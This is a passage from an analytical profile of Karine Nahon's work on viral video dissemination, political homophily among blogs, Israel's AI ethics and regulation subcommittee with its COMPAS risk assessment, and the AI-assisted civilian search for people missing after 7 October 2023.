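Walker described the laborious data collection at a conference in Seattle, and Bruns (2011) summarised the talk in *Methods for Tracking Viral Video Dissemination across the U.S. Blogosphere*. Nobody can predict which videos will go viral, so the team started with a chart of successful ones and searched YouTube by hand for copies and remixes. They bought viewing figures from a tracking company, wrote scripts to find links through Google's blog search, and ranked the blogs by traffic. The scripts found links to YouTube but missed videos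 embedded in blog pages.

The team then mapped when each kind of blog posted its links. A University of Washington press release gives the four groups:

| Type of blog | How the team identified it | Part in the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | Highest rate of linking to the top videos | Starts and drives it |
| Top general | More than 250,000 unique visitors over the period, without a political focus | Starts and drives it |
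| Top political | Other leading political blogs | Follows |
| Tail | All the rest | Follows and prolongs interest |

Only two blogs were in the elite group. The Huffington Post linked to 98 per cent of the top videos and Daily Kos to 75 per cent, and both consistently posted ahead of other political blogs. General blogs such as TechCrunch, and those attached to *Wired* and *The New York Times*, came next. Leading political blogs such as Talking Points Memo were much less influential than researchers had assumed.

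The timing is good evidence of who followed whom, but weaker evidence that the blogs caused the videos to spread. Editors at a large blog may be quick to spot videos that would have spread anyway. The group also studied only successful videos, so it could not tell whether a link from the Huffington Post made success more likely. Testing that would have required data on videos that the Huffington Post promoted but that failed to spread. Both elite blogs were liberal, and a Democrat won the election with unusual online enthusiasm, so the pattern may not hold for conservative media or other years.

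### Links across the political divide

Nahon and Hemsley also used the election data to study homophily, the tendency to connect with people like oneself. If blogs linked only to their own side, the internet would be dividing its readers, but if they also linked to the other side, it might be helping people argue with each other.

In an earlier paper, "Democracy.com", the pair examined how the top 50 political blogs treated 83 viral videos over two years. Liberal and conservative blogs tended to link to different videos, according to a passage reproduced on Good Authority, a political science site. Popular videos also attracted more links, a bandwagon effect. The pair found some links across the political divide, mostly to videos that either side could use, and were fairly hopeful about the internet as a place for political exchange.

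The later *Homophily in the Guise of Cross-Linking* (Nahon and Hemsley, 2014) was much less hopeful. It examined influential liberal and conservative blogs in three ways: which blogs linked to each other, which videos each blog linked to, and how individual posts presented those videos. The third mattered most because link counts don't distinguish criticism from praise. Combining the counts with a reading of the posts, Nahon and Hemsley found that the few links across the political divide mostly served to attack the other side and strengthen the blogger's existing position.

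Hemsley gave Salmons the example of a liberal blogger who links to a conservative video and complains that conservatives are running attack ads again. Readers who click the link already expect an attack ad, so they hardly take in the video's message. The link crosses the political divide but leads to no discussion.

This is the most useful result of the virality research, because it shows how a common measure of open-mindedness can mislead. But the study established only how bloggers presented the videos, not how readers understood them. Some readers may have watched an opponent's video and found it persuasive. Influential political bloggers are also unusually partisan, so their habits are weak evidence of how ordinary users share things with friends.

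### Tweets from the Occupy protests

The group moved on from blogs to Twitter. In October 2011, its Social Media Lab at the University of Washington began collecting tweets about the Occupy movement, the protests against economic inequality that started on Wall Street. By February 2013 it had more than 80 million, according to *SoMe tools for social media research* (Walker, Hemsley and colleagues, 2013). Mason directed the lab, and Josef Eckert worked on the data with Walker, Hemsley and Nahon.

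The team found early on that Twitter served as the Occupy movement's information hub. The researchers also looked at the movement's blogs, Facebook pages and websites, and found that people seemed to hear news first on Twitter, according to the University of Washington's *SoMe Lab wins best poster at IPP*. The work won a prize at Oxford in 2012. That year, Nahon and Manuel Castells, the sociologist whose definition of power she had criticised, compared protest movements in Spain and Israel.

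The National Science Foundation grant was mainly for the lab to build free, open-source software that would let social scientists without programming skills collect and map such data, with the Occupy tweets as the test case. Grantome, a database of research awards, lists a total of $1,013,118 and an end date of September 2017. The total is slightly higher than the one Nahon lists, and the term is two years longer than the three years that Research Live (2012) reported at the start.

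### Reception and later evidence

*Going Viral* won two awards in 2014 and has also been published in Arabic. In a review for the London School of Economics, Soo (2014) called it "concise and insightful" and thought it achieved its aims. The book has the same weakness as the blog study. Nearly all of its cases are successes, so it describes how things go viral better than it explains why most things don't.

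Sharad Goel and three colleagues later tested the mixture of forces on a much larger scale in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016). They traced a billion cases of something spreading on Twitter, including news stories, videos and petitions. For each, they measured the average number of steps between pairs of people in the chain of sharing. If one account sends a link to 100 people and it stops there, the average is just under 2. If the same 101 people pass it from one to the next, the average is 34.

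Popular items spread by both routes in almost every combination, as Nahon and Hemsley had argued. But the averages were usually low, even for the most popular items, and an item's popularity depended largely on its largest broadcast. This supports their emphasis on gatekeepers, but it also suggests that much of what people call viral is closer to broadcasting than their definition allows.

The evidence on homophily is more mixed. Facebook (2015) studied users who stated their politics and found that on average 23 per cent of their friends were on the opposing side. Of the serious news their friends shared, 29.5 per cent cut across political lines. Facebook's ranking of the feed lowered that share only slightly, to 28.5 per cent of what users saw, and users' own choices lowered it to 24.9 per cent of what they clicked on. So ordinary users saw the other side's news far more often than the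 blog studies would suggest.

Facebook had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its figures measure exposure but not how the friend had framed the story. Nahon and Hemsley's result gives reason to doubt that all of this exposure was real exchange. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues examined news exposure among 208 million American Facebook users around the 2020 election and found high political segregation. Segregation was higher in what users saw than in what they could have seen, and higher still in what they engaged with. Homophily has therefore persisted under ranked feeds, and this evidence suggests that the feeds add to it.

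Nahon's claim that platform design is never neutral has held up best. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. Users who switched to it became more conservative on some issues and began following conservative activists, whom they still followed after switching back. A journalist in Stelter's position today would depend much more on X's ranking to reach people.

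Forwarding is the most outdated of the conditions. TikTok mostly shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, so a video can reach millions of strangers even if few viewers send it to anyone. The company's software spreads it from one network to the next, as people like Stelter do in the book. Researchers could keep the definition by counting a like, or watching to the end, as forwarding, since both can influence what the system shows to others. But Nahon and Hemsley consider the decision to share central to virality, and someone who only watches a video to the end hasn't made that decision.

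## Artificial intelligence in policy and in an emergency

In her research on gatekeeping and virality, Nahon examined systems that other people had designed. She has also worked more directly on artificial intelligence (AI). She proposed rules for it in 2019 and used it to search for missing people in 2023.

### The subcommittee on ethics and regulation

Israel's prime minister launched the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems in 2018 to draw up a national plan for AI. The initiative's chairmen were Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, two Tel Aviv University professors who had helped shape the country's cyber policy. Hundreds of experts from universities, industry and government volunteered in its 15 groups. Nahon led the group on ethics and regulation, which had to find a way to protect people from the harms of AI without holding back an industry important to Israel's economy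 and security.

The group reached its conclusions in November 2019. Nahon and five co-authors published them in Hebrew in September 2020, as part of the National Initiative's report to the prime minister. A month later, *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020) summarised and quoted them in English for a Council of Europe committee. Leehe Friedman coordinated the National Initiative. The co-chairs, not Nahon's group, are responsible for the overall strategy, including its call for the minimum regulation needed to maintain adequate ethical standards.

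Nahon's group thought AI differed from older software in several ways. It tends to intensify existing inequality, because it learns from records of an unequal society and because people wrongly treat its results as scientific truth. It also shifts value judgements from professionals trained to make them, such as doctors and lawyers, to engineers. The group proposed six principles:

- Fairness, meaning substantial equality, no bias or discrimination, and no widening of social and educational gaps.
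- Accountability, which covers openness about how a system reaches decisions, explanations for the people affected, and a clear division of ethical and legal responsibility.
- Human rights, including bodily integrity, privacy, autonomy, and civil and political rights.
- Cyber and information security.
- Safety, both during development and in use.
- A competitive market.

Ben-Israel and colleagues remark that competition is probably the principle that other documents on AI ethics cite least often. The group argued that companies with huge stores of data can keep newcomers out, and that concentrated economic power can become political power. Nahon's gatekeeping theory gives alternatives a similar role. The group also wrote that "Technology is not neutral", as Nahon had argued about social media platforms in 2016. Much of the rest was less original, since the group relied extensively on the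 work of a European Union expert panel.

The principles can conflict. If members of a minority withhold personal data to protect their privacy, a system has less data about them to learn from and may treat them worse. The group wanted the state to enable data collection while securing the data and strictly protecting privacy.

Under autonomy, the group warned about deepfakes, synthetic recordings that are hard to tell from real ones. It gave the example of a fake film of a leader declaring war and recommended that the state examine such technologies in a separate report. It also feared that personalised news would hide opposing arguments from people and leave them open to influence campaigns, including foreign interference in elections. Nahon's finding about hostile links between political blogs suggests that showing people the other side's material would not by itself solve this problem.

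### Matching regulation to risk

The group compared four kinds of regulation and decided where each would be suitable. This is a shortened version of its table:

| Kind of regulation | Where the group thought it suitable | A weakness the group listed |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated legislation | Medium and high risk | Enforcement comes only after the event |
| Court rulings under existing law | Medium risk, where the technology's development is unclear | Courts usually deal with the more obvious harms |
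| Professional standards | Low and medium risk | Enforcement still depends on the law |
| Self-regulation, such as ethical codes | Low risk, and high risk where technology moves too fast for legislation | There is no reliable enforcement |

The last row is the weakest part of the scheme, because some of the most dangerous and fastest-moving systems would get the least enforcement. The group's overall model partly corrects this by combining self-regulation with legislation for high-risk uses, but that works only if the legislature acts in time. The group also thought that every alternative to legislation favors strong players, which is a serious problem because the group made competition an ethical principle.

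Under its 11 guidelines for regulators, the Competition Authority would stop companies from passing risks and costs down to weaker firms, and the Privacy Protection Authority would get resources to work on making data anonymous. Companies could try out new systems in "regulatory sandboxes", controlled tests supervised by a regulator. In some cases the state might require an assessment of a system's effects.

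The group did not settle whether Israel should have one central AI regulator. A central body could make consistent policy but might over-regulate everything at once, whereas separate regulators for health, transport or finance could experiment more but would produce uneven rules.

### One system taken through the group's tool

The group also designed a tool to help developers and managers find ethical problems early. It consists of seven questions about a product's likely effects and a map of the development stages at which past systems went wrong.

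One of the group's test cases was COMPAS, a system that several American districts adopted to help judges assess how dangerous a detainee is. A candid developer might answer the seven questions about it like this:

1. *How much could it harm an individual?* A great deal, since a wrong score can help to keep someone in jail.
2. *How far could it affect people's perceptions?* Considerably, because a judge may take the score for a scientific finding.
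3. *How much could it damage the public?* Errors could free a dangerous person or weaken trust in the courts.
4. *Does it affect the allocation of public resources?* Yes, including places in jail.
5. *Is the development team diverse enough?* Outsiders can't easily tell, and the question does not define "enough".
6. *What damage could follow from misuse or loss of control?* Serious damage, for example if courts used the scores for decisions they were not designed for.
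7. *Is there a fast way to spot unexpected ethical failures?* No. If a judge detains someone because of a high score, nobody finds out whether that person would have been harmless if released.

These answers clearly make COMPAS a high-risk system. Under the group's model, legislation and self-regulation should therefore constrain it before use, rather than judges correcting the damage afterwards. But Ben-Israel and colleagues give no rule for turning the seven answers into a level of risk, so a company that wanted a low rating could probably justify one.

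The map has eight columns for the stages of development, from defining the business need to monitoring the product after launch. Its ten rows are the ethical principles, some of them subdivided. The group numbered ten real cases and entered each number in the cells where that case had raised a problem. A cell with one case counts as low frequency, two as medium, and three or more as high.

COMPAS appears in 26 of the 80 cells, more than any other case. Six of those cells are for fairness, six for safety and five for human rights, and the other nine are spread over accountability, transparency and explainability. The lesson for developers of similar systems is to check for unfairness at nearly every stage, because a single test before launch would come too late to fix a badly chosen goal or biased data.

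The map doesn't settle what fairness requires, however. The group cited a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The system's maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. When two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards, so someone has to choose between them.

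The word "frequency" is also misleading. The group chose ten systems that had raised ethical problems and did not count those that passed through the same stages safely, so the map cannot show a failure rate. The map gives each case equal weight, so in the safety row, a computer game whose AI-guided players built unbeatable weapons counts as much as the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

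The group acknowledged that the map leaves out the severity of harm, and told organisations to choose cases relevant to their own product and keep updating them. Used this way, the map is a good checklist of past accidents, and its cases give developers a better idea of what to look for than a general statement that systems should be fair. One case is a medical system that rated pneumonia as less dangerous for people with asthma. These patients had survived because doctors gave them intensive care early, not because their risk was low.

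### What the government adopted

Nahon's group had a limited influence on national policy. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*, the justice ministry drew on the group's conclusions, among other sources, for a paper on AI policy, regulation and ethics. The innovation minister released the recommendations for public comment in October 2022, and the innovation ministry announced a policy on 17 December 2023.

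The 2023 policy resembles the group's proposals in several ways. It asks the regulator for each industry to take the lead, to adjust rules to the level of risk and to use sandboxes. It also favours non-binding tools where they are suitable, and alignment with international rules. These ideas were common by then, so the resemblance would be weak evidence of influence without the justice ministry's acknowledgement.

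The government left out much of what Nahon's group had proposed. The policy's six ethical principles do not include competition. They closely follow those of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and begin with growth and Israeli leadership in innovation. The group had thought dedicated legislation suitable for medium and high risks, but in 2022 the government saw no need for a law specifically about AI. The 2023 recommendations also included developing a unified risk-management tool, four years after Nahon's group had designed its own.

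The policy's largest omission is the state. It covers only the private sector, and the government assigned the question of public services to a separate committee. The policy would therefore not cover a court's use of a system like COMPAS.

The National Initiative proposed spending NIS 10 billion over five years and creating a national AI administration in the Prime Minister's Office, but the government agreed to much less money. In August 2021 it approved NIS 550 million as the first of two phases, and in February 2023 it adopted a national programme with a ceiling of NIS 500 million up to 2026. When the Israel Tech Policy Institute assessed the new policy, the government had not yet allocated money for the centre meant to coordinate it.

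A later committee under Yaakov Nagel, an associate of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, asked for far more. CTech's *Nagel Committee submits AI report to Netanyahu* lists its proposals, including NIS 25 billion over five years, a national language model and tax incentives. The committee also wanted an AI headquarters in the Prime Minister's Office, much as the National Initiative had. Critics complained that it had not weighed costs against benefits. Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, worried that it had preferred status symbols to steps that would advance the field.

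### The search for the missing

For the first nine months of 2023, Nahon helped lead protests against the government's plan to overhaul the judiciary. At 10 a.m. on 7 October, eight or nine of the protest leaders met on Zoom and decided to set up a Civilian War Room. They believed that about 30 people had died and that they could help evacuate others. By the afternoon they had cancelled the 150 protests planned for that evening.

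The next morning Nahon offered to take charge of finding missing people. She expected the job to last five or six hours, but it took three and a half weeks. She described the work in a talk at Tel Aviv University on 5 February 2024, and the figures below are hers, as reported in ISRAEL21c's *How volunteers used AI to identify the missing from October 7*. Dan Halutz, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, and Ari Harel, a technology executive, led the search with her. Their centre, at the Expo Tel Aviv convention centre, was separate from one led by Refael Franco.

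Neither the army nor the interior ministry could say how many people had been in the area during the attacks. Nahon wrote to the 25,000 members of her protest WhatsApp groups, and the next day 1,500 volunteers were at work. They asked anyone who had been there for photographs, videos and lists of names, and they copied material from TikTok, Telegram and WhatsApp. Hamas alone had 150 Telegram channels. The volunteers had to save its videos before the platforms removed them, because these routine removals, a form of gatekeeping in Nahon's theory, were destroying evidence.

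In two days the volunteers collected 200,000 videos, about 133 per volunteer. They later also received official footage from security and body-worn cameras.

Ordinary recognition software had limited use because it relied on faces, and in many videos a face was missing or covered in blood. The team built tools that let volunteers tag what they saw, which produced searchable descriptions of the footage. Volunteers then tried to identify people by face, voice, tattoos, jewellery and the pattern on their pyjamas. Those with graphics skills improved poor images to help the software. When people noticed white Toyota trucks in some of the attackers' videos, they trained the system to look for them in all the attackers' videos.

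Nahon had earlier campaigned against Israel's biometric database. The Civilian War Room used facial recognition.

Hostages usually disappeared from view once their captors had taken them into Gaza, but the captors kept appearing online, so the team searched for the captors. It combined network analysis, which maps who is connected to whom, with software that processes written language to try to learn more about the hostages. Nahon did not say how many hostages this helped to trace.

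Fifteen government agencies and security forces were waiting for results. Nahon required every volunteer to work on site and to be completely sure of a sighting before reporting it. The volunteers began with a list of as many as 10,000 names and cut it to about 4,300 in three days. After three and a half weeks they had established what had happened to all but 50, and they handed their data to government and security officials.

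Those totals cover the whole operation, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Israeli authorities later counted about 1,200 people killed and 251 taken hostage in the attacks. Even if all of them had been on the list of 4,300, about 2,850 people on it would have been neither dead nor captive. Volunteers may have settled many of those cases by reaching the person or a relative. The hardest cases, in which someone had to recognise a body or a captive in a video, were probably far fewer.

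Nahon also said that her team had invented at least six new algorithms. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the team is not authorised to share its techniques with other countries. Voice recognition and network analysis were well established by 2023, so much of the novelty may have been in quickly adapting and combining such methods.

She believed the team could rebuild the centre in two hours after another disaster. That is plausible for the software and procedures. Finding 1,500 volunteers in a day would be harder without a protest movement that was already organised and in touch.

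Nahon's honours for the search include a Medal of Distinction from the Peres Center for Peace and Innovation, which she received on 28 February 2024 as one of 20 "heroines of October 7".

### Nahon on AI and human judgement

In the Tel Aviv talk, Nahon called AI "wonderful" and said that it could solve problems people had not thought they could solve, but that "technology alone was not enough". She thought the search depended on creating a space where people asked the right questions, so she did not look for one particular algorithm and told anyone with an idea to start working on it. For example, a person realised that the Toyota trucks mattered, and the software then looked for them in far more footage than that person could have watched.

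Her view is consistent with her ethics group's warning against treating a system's output as scientific truth. But the search departed from another of the group's recommendations, that organisations set up a testing environment before they use an AI system. Nahon said that the war room, unlike a laboratory, had no time to test and experiment. She insisted on certainty before anyone reported a sighting, and this had to make up for the missing tests. ISRAEL21c does not report how often the volunteers or their software were wrong.
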